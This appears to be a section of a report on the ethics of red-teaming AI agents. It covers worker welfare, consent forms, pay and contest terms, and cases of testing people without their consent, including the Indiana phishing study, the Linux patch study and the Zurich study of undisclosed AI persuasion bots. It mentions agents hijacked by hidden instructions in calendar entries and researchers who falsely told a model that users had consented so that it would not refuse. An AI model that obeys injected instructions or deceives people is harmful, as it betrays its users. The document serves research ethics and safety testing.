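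**Warnings.** Several content workers told Zhang and colleagues that they had expected an easy job. One called her own team's current job advertisement "absurdly vague" about the work and its impact. A useful warning names the kinds of material and the tasks, for example "you will impersonate a bereaved relative to obtain money", because people can't judge from the words "sensitive content" whether to decline. Warnings mainly help by letting unsuited people stay away. There is little reason to think that they make the material easier to bear.

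Researchers have tried blurring pictures, showing them in grey, slowing videos and muting the sound. Workers in the *AURA* survey who spent longer stretches with content found blurring and blocked faces more useful. But people's needs differ. One interviewee relied on a black-and-white filter, while another viewed images unfiltered to understand the context. These tools are worth providing when an agent handles pictures, video or voice, but they do little for text, especially text the red-teamer partly wrote.

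**Time limits.** In the *AURA* survey, people who worked longer without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so the length of the stretch accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in sleep. Together with the moderators' higher distress under daily exposure, this is a decent reason to set limits, but it doesn't show what they should be. An organiser could start with an hour and a half, the stretch that red-teamers in the survey already worked. Breaks must also carry no penalty. Spence and colleagues found more distress among moderators who felt bad about taking them, and a prize for each successful attack gives people a reason to feel bad. A contest can't control what entrants do at home, but it can cap daily submissions so that nobody loses their place by stopping.

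Pendse and colleagues take the idea of rotating red-teamers between tasks from social work, where researchers advised managers to give each person a varied caseload. Spence and DeMarco also cite evidence that rotating the type of content, together with compulsory breaks, reduces distress in other high-exposure jobs. In an agent campaign, someone who has spent three days on romance fraud could move to hiding instructions in calendar entries, which is a technical puzzle with no victim to imagine. Moving her to judging other people's romance fraud attacks would be a poor rotation, because she would still be reading the same kind of material.

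Actors use exercises called de-roling to leave a role. After a performance, they do something that marks the end of the part, and often talk with others about how it felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers use a separate username or computer profile for attacks, and think of the attacker as another person they work alongside. Journalists who handle traumatic footage have similar rituals, such as imagining that they put on a raincoat before they start. These exercises cost little, take a few minutes and make some sense if the problem is shame about oneself. An organiser should make them optional and not promise that they work.

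**Peer support** has the strongest survey evidence of any protection. In the survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed, as were those who heard how their work helped users. Frequent exposure no longer significantly predicted distress once the analysis controlled for these two factors and for guilt about breaks. Distress may also reduce support, because people who feel wretched often stop talking to colleagues. Peer support is still probably worth providing in a campaign, particularly for contractors who work alone. The organiser could run a weekly call for small groups and tell them which weaknesses the developer has fixed because of their attacks. Secrecy clauses need to allow these conversations, and the group should agree not to describe graphic material in detail, because it can upset listeners too.

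**Counselling that outlasts the contract.** The evidence for counselling is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, the distress that comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was no lower. Surveys can easily underrate counselling, because the people who feel worst are the most likely to seek it. Confidentiality seems important. About three in ten moderators had at least some concern about it, and these concerns were associated with more distress and secondary trauma. An outside provider that reports nothing to the organiser would help.

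Short contracts can also limit access to support. One interviewee in the *AURA* study said that wellbeing sessions were not for people employed through outside suppliers. A red-teamer on a two-week contract may lose access just as she first notices that she isn't sleeping. Miketta's participants still had some stress symptoms three weeks after watching distressing film clips, so support should continue after the contract ends. Three months of further support would be a sensible minimum for a campaign with graphic material. If the campaign involves only fake invoices, a telephone number and a few paid sessions on request are probably enough.

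A red-teamer's right to stop needs to be backed by a rule that requires the organiser to step in when she doesn't use it. Nearly every study tells participants that they may stop at any time. In the study by Slater and colleagues, the experimenter repeated this when people hesitated, but added that it was best for the experiment if they went on. Of the 12 who wanted to stop, six still completed all 20 shocks. They were hurting nobody and faced no penalty for leaving. If politeness or a sense of commitment can keep people going under those conditions, a red-teamer with a fee and a deadline may well carry on too long.

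In the example campaign, each of the 40 red-teamers could answer two questions at the end of each day, one about sleep and one about unwanted memories of the work. Anyone who reports trouble two days in a row would get a call from someone outside the company and an offer of different work at full pay. If three people report trouble with the same scenario, the company would withdraw it. These thresholds are guesses, and the company should revise them as answers come in. The company should respond to reports of trouble with a conversation, never a diagnosis, because many moderators scored above a questionnaire's threshold without having the disorder. Even if none of the 40 became seriously distressed, the true rate of serious distress could be as high as about 7 per cent. Several organisers would have to pool their counts before anyone could state the risk with confidence.

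### Replacing people with automated attackers

The surest way to protect red-teamers is to have software write the attacks. Researchers have used language models to attack other language models since at least 2022. Someone still has to tell the attacking model what to aim for, but one sentence of instruction replaces hundreds of messages written as a swindler or a bigot. If Pendse and colleagues are right about the burden of writing attacks, automation removes the most harmful part of the work.

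Red teaming will probably continue to need people, because some of the work consists of decisions that the organiser has to answer for. People have to choose which harms to look for and decide what counts as one. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies rarely explain how they make these choices. People also have to settle disputed cases, as human experts did in Gray Swan's 2025 contest on agents. Several workers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were confident that automation could not take over their jobs, but models have improved enormously since then, so their confidence is a poor guide to what software can do now.

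This still leaves people with a lot to read. About 3.4 per cent of attempts in that contest succeeded. At the same rate, an automated attacker making 100,000 attempts would produce some 3,400 successes, and checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than 280 hours. Software can do most of the sorting, and people can check a sample. But if an organiser has its red-teamers read every success, they are doing the work of content moderators, whose problems are much better documented.

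Pendse and colleagues also warn that automated attackers may handle the common cases and leave people with the strange and extreme ones, making the average hour of human work more disturbing even as total hours fall. This prediction may be wrong if models become good at the extreme cases too. An organiser can guard against the problem by using automated attackers for the worst material first, and by keeping people on work where their experience matters, such as noticing that an agent's reply would humiliate a particular kind of user. People who check the transcripts should have the same time limits and counselling as those who used to write them.

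## What must participants be told and promised before they agree?

Time limits, counselling and a choice of topics help a red-teamer only if she knows about them, and she can best insist on them before she signs. Section 46.116 of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) lists what researchers must tell people before they agree to take part. Many campaigns may fall outside the Common Rule, but any organiser can use the list to check its own consent forms.

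### The elements of consent

Researchers have to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, in language they understand, and a chance to discuss it. The consent form must begin with the main reasons for and against taking part. The table shows how the most relevant of the remaining consent elements apply to red-teamers and role-players.

| Element | For a red-teamer | For a role-player |
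|---|---|---|
| Purpose, length and procedures | What she will attack, for how long and by what methods | What work she will do with the agent, and that some problems may be staged |
| Foreseeable risks | The kinds of material she will read and the roles she will play | That tasks may go wrong and strangers may read her messages |
| Confidentiality | Who can connect her name with her attacks | Who can open her study account, including red-teamers |
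| Help after an injury, if the risk is more than minimal | Who pays for counselling, and for how long | The same, and who repairs any damage to her accounts |
| Whom to contact | Someone outside the team that runs the campaign | The same person, by a route the agent can't read or block |
| Freedom to leave | That she keeps what she has earned | The same, and that the organiser will disconnect the agent |
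| Later use of data | Whether her attacks may become test or training data | Whether anyone may reuse her messages |

An ethics board can let researchers leave out some of these elements, which matters when role-players must not know which events are attacks. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the omission, and not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the omission to participants afterwards. But a board that shortens the form in this way can't remove the general requirements, including the requirement to give participants the information a reasonable person would want. If a reasonable role-player would want to know that strangers may read her notes, the researchers must say so on the form.

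The general requirements also prohibit any wording that makes participants give up legal rights or releases the researchers from liability for negligence. Contest terms often include such wording. On its Arena site, Gray Swan has entrants agree that it "shall not be liable to entrants for any type of damages" related to the contest. A board applying the Common Rule could not accept that sentence in a consent form. Whether or not a court would enforce it, an injured entrant who read it might conclude that complaining was pointless.

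AI researchers often don't report what participants agreed to. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to search the papers of two large AI conferences for studies that had collected new data from people. Only 17.5 per cent of those papers reported obtaining consent. Some of the other researchers presumably obtained consent without mentioning it.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) leaves similar gaps. It describes three public exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024, including who could join and what participants did, but not what the organisers told, promised or paid them. The first, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal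 spoilers. In another, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

A short consent form would do for the exercise on film spoilers, but not for testing bias, because people may have to write insults about their own group. Humane Intelligence ran the remaining exercise with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name, and chose its red-teamers from the 30 best performers in the NIST event. The red-teamers may have known who the partner was. If they didn't, they lacked information a reasonable person would want before agreeing, since some people would help a standards institute but not an intelligence agency.

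### Risks that nobody can list

The Common Rule requires disclosure only of reasonably foreseeable risks, but organisers often hire red-teamers to find the unforeseeable ones. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that people looking for new risks often receive open-ended instructions and the freedom to test as they choose. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. That could be quite disturbing to hear, and it is hard to imagine a consent form that would have mentioned it.

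According to Ahmad and colleagues, instructions may cover the model's known abilities, its safeguards, the areas to test and how to record results. Participants need this information to do the work, but it doesn't cover how the work might affect them. Organisers sometimes provide an early version of a model without its safeguards, which is one of the design choices OpenAI lists. This choice affects both the testing and the participants, who will probably see worse material than they would from the finished product. Organisers should tell participants which version they are getting, even if the model's name is kept secret.

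When risks are uncertain, the regulation also provides for researchers to state that some are currently unforeseeable, and to promise to pass on new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. The statement is honest but gives people little to help them decide, so the promise is more useful if the organiser sets dates for these updates. Gray Swan released the scenarios for its 2025 contest on agents in weekly waves, and each wave would have been a good time to describe the new material and ask participants whether they wanted to continue.

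An organiser can also promise limits instead of listing every possible event. It can't predict everything that 40 strangers might do to a role-player's calendar, but it can promise her that none of them will threaten her, pretend to fire her or contact her family. She can judge that promise more easily than a long list of possibilities.

### Leaving without losing pay

Under the Common Rule, people may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. McKee applies this to pay, recommending that researchers pay those who leave early for the time they have spent. The structure of a fee can undermine this promise. Suppose an organiser pays a red-teamer $150 a day for ten days and a $500 bonus for finishing. If she leaves after eight days, she gets $1,200. At a flat $200 a day, which also comes to $2,000 over ten days, she would get $1,600. The bonus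 arrangement gives her $400 less for leaving at a point when she may most need to.

Contest rules can have a similar effect. In Gray Swan's 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, entrants had to earn at least $100 before the company paid them, and smaller sums carried over to later contests, presumably because small payments cost money to process. But someone who had won $90 and found the work upsetting could collect the money only by doing more of it. The organiser could let anyone who leaves for good collect what they have earned.

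Leaving is more complicated for a role-player because the agent may still have access to her account and could encounter a malicious email there during its next task. The Common Rule calls for participants to be told, where appropriate, how their involvement will end in an orderly way. In a live campaign, an orderly end means revoking the agent's access and closing the account on the day she leaves.

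### When an employee or student wants to refuse

Researchers must seek consent in circumstances that minimise coercion and undue influence. McKee warns that inviting a company's employees to take part can involve coercion, particularly when the researchers work there too. Even if no manager threatens her, an employee may agree because she expects a promotion decision next month or doesn't want to leave the unpleasant work to her colleagues.

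An employee can decline more freely if someone outside her chain of command does the recruiting and never tells her manager who declined. In a team of six, refusals are nearly impossible to keep secret because everyone will notice who is missing, so the organiser should recruit across the company or hire outsiders. If attacking the company's products is already part of an employee's job, she can't refuse all such work, but she can have a written right to refuse particular topics without giving a reason.

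Students need similar protection from their teachers. A lecturer who offers course credit for red teaming should offer the same credit for another task that takes about as long, and should not learn who chose which task until grades are final. A doctoral student whose supervisor runs the campaign is harder to protect, and the supervisor should normally leave her out unless she asks to join.

### What happens to the attacks afterwards

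Developers can use a successful attack long after a campaign ends to test their next model, train that model to resist it, or train another model to write similar attacks. The Common Rule's list of consent disclosures requires researchers who collect identifiable private information to state whether anyone might use it in future studies after removing people's identities. The list also covers commercial profit, but only from samples such as blood and tissue. An organiser that copies the list without adapting it could therefore fail to tell red-teamers that it intends to sell what they write.

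Attacks submitted to a contest can be shared and reused widely, as the 2025 contest shows. Gray Swan gave the sponsoring laboratories all the attacks so that they could build tests for their next models (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that Gray Swan's researchers also selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark and used it to test 19 models. NIST and several partners analysed the data from the later contest on prompt injection.

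Entrants could have expected much of this, since the contest page said they were helping laboratories secure their models. But the general Arena terms give Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use entrants' attacks for any purpose. That would include training a model to attack other systems, which some entrants might not want to help with. Gray Swan's promise not to train its own defences on the attacks doesn't rule this out, and it doesn't bind the partners.

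A red-teamer paid to find weaknesses can't reasonably forbid the organiser from fixing them. The consent form can therefore make the use of her attacks in repairs and internal tests a condition of taking part, while letting her choose whether to allow their publication and their use in training attacking models. The form should also state when withdrawal stops being possible, as McKee recommends. An organiser can delete an attack from a database, but can't easily remove its effects from a model already trained on it.

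Some contests also study the entrants. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), people tried to break into computer systems with and without an AI agent, and the company measured how much the agents helped. Entrants had to complete a survey to be eligible for prizes, and the company told them it would use their methods and performance in its research. The company was open enough about this, but a record of performing badly without the agent could embarrass a security professional, so entrants should know who will see their results and whether the company will use them to choose people for private contracts.

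### Too little money, or too much?

The 2025 contest's $171,800 in prizes averaged about $86 for each of its almost 2,000 participants, or just under 10 cents for each of their roughly 1.8 million attempts. If an attempt took one minute, the average would be about $5.70 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Few entrants received close to the average. Gray Swan's results list the total number of winners and the prizes of the ten people who made the agents misbehave in the most ways.

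| Entrants | Number | Prize money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | $53,712 | $5,371 |
| Other winners | 151 | $118,088 | $782 |
| Everyone else | About 1,800 | None paid | $0 |

One objection to prize competitions is that they rely on unpaid labour. The sponsors got more than 62,000 successful attacks for under $3 each in prize money, while about 92 per cent of participants won no money. The usual reply is that people take part for pleasure, practice and reputation, as they do in chess tournaments. That is convincing for someone who tries it for an evening, but less so for someone who spends a hundred hours because she expects to win. She can judge whether to enter only if she knows the odds, and an organiser could easily state on the entry page that about 8 per cent of entrants won money last time.

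The opposite worry is that large prizes tempt people past their limits. McKee calls this undue influence, where high pay persuades people to accept research that conflicts with their wellbeing. That doesn't justify paying badly for unpleasant work. If a task is too harmful to do for $500 a day, the organiser should change the task. In a contest, it also matters how the next hour affects the prize. The top five in 2025 all finished with 924 successes and were ranked by speed. First place paid $2,000 and fifth paid $1,000, so a day's rest could have cost one of them several hundred dollars. The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews, which may have mattered more than the cash to anyone looking for work.

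A contest can pay most people too little and still push the leaders too hard. A campaign that recruits red-teamers can avoid both problems by paying for their time and adding a small, capped bonus. McKee suggests an hourly rate based on a living wage, with extra pay up to a stated limit. Prize contests can't pay everyone who signs up this way, but they can divide the prize money more evenly and stop using speed to break ties.

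Whatever the payment, participants must know what they have to do to earn it. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reserves the right in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* to change the judging criteria "at any time without notice", and makes its decisions final. Organisers sometimes have to correct a faulty rule, but they can announce the change and judge earlier attacks by the old rule, so that nobody loses money they had already earned.

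### Legal risk and secrecy

People who attack AI systems may be breaking the owner's terms of service, and sometimes the law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote about outside researchers who test released models without an invitation. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. From informal discussions with colleagues, Longpre and colleagues concluded that fear of such consequences leads researchers to delay their work or choose safer topics, such as attacks that produce text rather than misuse of a model's tools. If so, legal uncertainty discourages research on tool misuse, which is needed to test agents.

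Two proposed protections for researchers are called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company promises not to take action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Good faith means designing the work to avoid harming people and using the results mainly to improve safety. Under the technical one, the company doesn't suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or the company could offer a transparent appeal. In 2025 Longpre and others extended the proposal, calling on companies to run flaw-reporting programmes that include legal protection.

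Even careful researchers can't count on safe-harbour protection. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that they asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no response, and left those models out. This is one team's experience, but a general safe harbour would have made the request unnecessary.

Red-teamers in an organised campaign have the organiser's permission, though it may not cover everything they touch. If the company in the example campaign built its office agent on another developer's model, whose terms prohibit attacks, it needs that developer's written permission before the red-teamers start. The company also can't authorise them to break into the hotel's computers, even if the agent offers to help. Entrants take on another risk under Gray Swan's Arena terms, which require them to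 confirm that they know of no conflicting obligation to an employer. A security engineer could easily overlook a clause in her employment contract that gives her employer rights over such work, so the form should tell her in plain words to check.

Secrecy agreements can put red-teamers' health at risk as well as their legal position. McKee notes that even an agreement that allows people to report harm can deter them from doing so, because its complex language makes them afraid of being sued or losing their pay. The confidentiality clause in Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) lasts five years, or longer for trade secrets. It allows disclosure when a court or the law requires it and when people need to establish their rights, but makes no exception for talking to a doctor or therapist. The company wrote these terms for customers, and they may not govern red-teamers. But an organiser that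 adapted them for a campaign would leave distressed participants unsure whether they could tell a counsellor what they had read.

The contest had a milder rule that required entrants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the 2025 event, which stopped people from copying each other's attacks. Read literally, even that rule would stop an entrant from showing her therapist a conversation that keeps her awake. The organiser can fix this by adding one sentence that names the people entrants may always talk to.

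### Does fuller information change what red-teamers find?

An organiser might worry that careful explanations make red-teamers cautious and the agent look safer than it is. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and offer some evidence about instructions but none about consent. Some instructions told attackers to make the AI behave badly, while others defined each category of harm in detail. Some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

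They then used simulations to test the effect of instructions. They took five sets of instructions written for people, from organisations including Anthropic and Gray Swan, and had a language model rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail. Another copy of the model followed the resulting 45 versions to attack five models. Across 20,812 usable attempts, the success rate was 15.1 per cent when the instructions defined harm and 18.7 per cent when they didn't. It was 21.7 per cent when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't.

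These figures are weak evidence for telling participants less. They compare whole sets, some of the five with definitions and some without, so other differences between the sets may explain some of the gap. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may trigger a safety refusal, which is plausible for a model but unlikely for a paid human attacker. A definition inside a task also differs from a warning beforehand that the task involves, say, descriptions of suicide.

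Even if definitions did reduce human success by that much, about a quarter more attempts would make up the loss, which is a modest amount of extra work for letting people know what they are agreeing to. A large contest could measure the effect by giving half its entrants a full account of the risks and the other half the usual page, with the full account available on request. With 1,000 people in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation in the number of scenarios each person breaks.

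### Clauses for the example campaign

The company needs separate forms for its 40 red-teamers and 10 role-players. The main clauses for red-teamers might read as follows, with illustrative sums.

> For ten days you will try to make an office agent leak information or take harmful actions. You will write messages in which you pretend to be someone else, including people in distress. You may refuse any topic without giving a reason. The agent may produce things that neither of us expects. If we learn of a new risk, we will tell you and ask whether you want to continue. We pay $200 for each day you start, even if you stop early, plus $25 for each attack that meets the attached criteria, up to $250 for all attacks. If you leave, you keep everything you have earned. We will use your attacks to repair and test the agent. You can tick one box to let us publish them as well, and another to let us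 use them to train models that attack other systems. You can change either answer until 30 days after the campaign. We and the model's developer permit attacks within the rules of engagement, and neither of us will take legal action over them. We can't give you permission to attack anyone else's systems, and we ask you to check that your employer allows you to do this work. We also ask you to keep the agent's weaknesses confidential, but you may always tell a doctor, therapist, lawyer, regulator or ethics board whatever you need to, and you may talk to other red-teamers here about how the work affects you. You give up no legal rights by signing. If the work harms you, you can call the number below. The person who answers does not work for us, and we will pay for the counselling sessions listed there, even after your contract ends.

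The role-players' form can be shorter, but it has to warn them about other people's actions as well as their own work.

> We want to learn how people work with an office agent, including what happens when it makes mistakes or meets security problems. We may stage some of these problems, and we won't tell you at the time which ones. People you don't know may read anything in your study account, so we will give you invented documents and ask you to keep your own out of it. Nobody working for us may threaten you, pretend to fire you or contact you outside the study account. If anything worries you, please call the number below instead of using the agent. You can stop at any time, and we will pay you for every day you started and disconnect the agent the same day. Whether you leave early or stay to the end, we will then tell you about every staged problem that affected you, and you can withdraw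 your messages and recordings.

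## May people be used as targets without being told?

Unwitting targets don't get the protection of a consent form, because the organiser wants to see how they act when they have no reason to expect a test. Researchers have run such tests for about twenty years, mostly by sending fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages scammers use to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

### When an ethics board may waive consent

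The Common Rule allows research on people who haven't agreed to it, but only if an ethics board finds and documents that the study meets five conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations lists them in section 46.116(f):

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses private information or biological samples that identify people, it could not practicably use them in a form that doesn't.
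4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

A board that only shortens a consent form must keep the general consent requirements, but a full waiver removes those too. Researchers who tell participants nothing therefore have fewer duties than those who tell them part of the truth, which is a good reason for boards to apply the five conditions strictly.

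Because phishing emails are part of daily life, it is reasonable to conclude that a crude fake from an unknown bank adds no more than minimal risk. That conclusion is less reasonable for a message that uses the name of the target's friend. The minimal-risk condition also covers only harm. A researcher who secretly read someone's diary and put it back might do no harm, but the owner would still have a complaint. A board has to consider that kind of complaint under the fourth condition.

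The second and fourth conditions are vague, and universities have tried to make them more specific. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, guidance from William & Mary, an American university, requires researchers to show that they can't answer their question without concealment. It also forbids concealment that exposes people to more risk than they would have accepted if fully informed. A board can't ask the targets whether they would accept the risk, but it can have the researchers ask similar people.

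### The Indiana phishing study

The best-known waiver for a phishing test went to researchers at Indiana University for *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005). In April 2005, they collected information about students' friendships from social network sites. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a website outside the university that asked for their university username and password. The university's login system checked each password, and the researchers stored none of them.

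Of the 487 students who received a message from a supposed friend, 349 (72 per cent) entered a valid password. In a control group that received the same message from an invented stranger at the university, 15 of 94 (16 per cent) did. The site then displayed a message saying the server was overloaded and to try again later, and some students entered their passwords more than 80 times.

The ethics board exempted the data collection from review, but the full committee considered the phishing itself. It waived consent because warning the students would have affected the result. The researchers later emailed an explanation to 921 people who had received the messages and 810 whose addresses they had faked, and invited them to comment anonymously on a blog.

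Only 30 people complained to the university's support centre, and seven asked the researchers to exclude their data. Most of the 440 posts on the blog were supportive, but some students called the study illegal or fraudulent and wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Many believed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Some people whose addresses the researchers had faked thought their computers had a virus, and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily. The test took place near the end of the semester, when students were already under strain. The researchers closed the blog after three days because of abusive posts, some from outsiders attacking the students who had complained.

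The small number of complaints is limited evidence that most targets were not badly upset. Hundreds of students fell for the email, but nobody who posted on the blog admitted to it, which Jagatic and colleagues describe as denial. People too embarrassed to admit it anonymously are unlikely to have complained to a support centre under their own names.

Testing people without asking them also risks deceiving them for very little benefit. In a third group, a programming error sent 260 students a message that they seemed to have written themselves, so the results could not answer the question the researchers had designed the test for. A trial run on a few volunteers would probably have revealed the error.

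In another Indiana study, *Real-World Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz imitated messages from the auction site eBay and found that about 11 per cent of users would give up their login details. The links led to the real eBay, and the researchers learned only that someone had logged in. The ethics board waived debriefing because it judged that only being told about the experiment was likely to upset people.

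### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, which maintainers then review. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether a patch that fixed a small problem could introduce a new one unnoticed.

The researchers sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail accounts, according to the programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference that had accepted their paper. One patch was unrelated to the study and was sent by accident. Another turned out to be valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The maintainers rejected the other three, which contained bugs, though not always because of the bugs.

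Wu and Lu had not consulted an ethics board. After people objected to a summary of the paper on Twitter in November 2020, the conference chairs told them to ask their university's board, which decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The committee called this late request a mistake and found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment to judge it properly.

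Whether the board was right depends on what counts as a human subject. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the US government's online edition of the rules, defines one as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction. Interaction includes communication, and Wu and Lu communicated with the maintainers. It seems more natural to call the maintainers subjects than to argue, in the board's defense, that Wu and Lu were collecting information about a review process and not about the reviewers. The process consisted of particular people reading code and deciding whether to trust it, and the study recorded how well they did.

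The committee could not agree on this point, but it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of other people it affected, and it criticised the lack of debriefing. It also concluded that an experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. If so, the study would have failed the second condition for a waiver even if the board had treated the maintainers as subjects.

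Michael Oakes, the incoming head of research at Minnesota, defended the board's view. He told Times Higher Education, in *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), that oversight of such experiments belonged with the university department, but he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. Das (2021) reports in *The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy* that they did not ask because maintainers who knew about the study would have watched for bad patches. The researchers could have asked one senior maintainer, who would have kept the study secret from the reviewers and stopped any dangerous patch in time.

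In April 2021 the same group sent more poor-quality patches. These were part of a different project and were sent in good faith, according to *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021). By then the maintainers no longer trusted the group. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the whole university from contributing, and developers had to review 435 of its earlier contributions again, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports. Even at 15 minutes each, those reviews would take more than 100 hours. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. They gave the lesson as "Do not trust ourselves on determining human research" in an apology that a reader quoted in a comment on the LWN news article *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021).

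If a hijacked agent asks a clerk to pay an invoice and the red-teaming organiser records whether she pays, the organiser is studying the clerk. This is true even if the organiser argues that it is testing the agent and not the staff.

### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich deceived members of the public, not just a few specialists as the Linux researchers had done with some lines of code. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts run by language models to post more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They did not disclose that software had written the comments, although the forum's rules require this.

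Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the target user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, presumably so that it would not refuse.

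A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. Many members were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

A university ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand. According to the university, the committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators also said that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review.

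The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, that the danger of AI persuasion was important to study, and that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible. They were right that the danger was important to study. Manual checks can catch threats and insults, but they can't identify a reader who has been raped and will confide in the invented victim.

Swiss researchers don't work under the Common Rule, but its conditions are still a useful test. The study probably exceeded minimal risk for some people, and alternatives existed. OpenAI had already measured persuasion using posts from the same forum. It had models write replies and paid people to rate them, without posting the replies on Reddit. That method can't show whether people change their minds about their own opinions, but researchers could have studied this with recruits who agreed to discuss their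 opinions with partners who might or might not be human.

### Testing people who have enrolled

Researchers have tested AI-written phishing on people who had already joined a study. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants. The language models they used are now far out of date, but even those could search the web for information about each participant and write a personal message. In 2025 Reuters reporters worked with Heiding to send emails written by several chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California.

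The table sets these results beside those from people who did not know that they were in a study.

| Test | Enrolled beforehand? | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, message from a "friend" | No | Entering a valid password | 72% |
| Indiana, message from a stranger | No | Entering a valid password | 16% |
| Indiana, imitation of eBay | No | Giving up login details | About 11% |
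| Heiding and colleagues, personal AI-written email | Yes | Clicking a link | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues, ordinary spam | Yes | Clicking a link | 12% |
| Reuters, AI-written emails to older people | Yes | Clicking a link | About 11% |

These rates can't show exactly how much enrolment reduces realism, because the studies used different messages, people and definitions of success. They do show that enrolled people still fall for good phishing. In both the Indiana study and the one by Heiding and colleagues, the personal message worked 4.5 times as often as the impersonal one. The close match is partly luck, since Heiding's figure for spam rests on about three clicks. But similar ratios make sense if knowing about the study makes everyone somewhat more careful. That caution affects all groups, so it distorts a comparison between attacks less than an estimate of how often either would succeed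 in real life.

An estimate that is too low can still be useful. If half of the volunteers in a study click, the company knows it has a serious problem, whatever the rate would be among people who hadn't signed up. A rate of 2 per cent would be harder to interpret, because the attack could be weak or the volunteers could have been on guard.

None of these tests measured how much harm enrolment prevented. Enrolment clearly addresses the complaint of the Indiana students who were angry that nobody had asked them. It also lets people avoid the test if they have a particular reason to, which matters for older volunteers. Someone who lost her savings to a fraudster last year can decline to enrol, but an unannounced test would still reach her.

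### The argument that attackers give no notice

People who defend unannounced tests point out that criminals don't warn their victims, so a test with a warning measures a different situation. Peter Finn, a psychologist, and Markus Jakobsson, who worked on both Indiana studies, defended such tests in 2007. *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, quotes their argument that a phishing study should not affect people's welfare as long as the researchers keep any personal information secure. They don't think a waiver of consent violates a personal right, and add that "the right to know the truth is not a recognized absolute right". They also suggest that debriefing might do more harm than the test.

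Unannounced tests are more realistic and therefore more accurate, but that does not by itself justify them. Researchers have duties towards the people they study, so a criminal's conduct sets no standard for them. They already give up some realism when keeping it would do too much harm. The Indiana researchers tested only students of the university and never stored a password, though a criminal would have observed neither limit. Telling people about a test also makes it less realistic, and that loss has to be weighed in the same way.

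The claim about rights also has a problem. The fourth condition requires a board to check that the waiver won't adversely affect people's rights. If being tested without consent never affects a right, the condition protects only other rights, such as privacy. That reading is possible, but it assumes an answer to the question the angry students raised.

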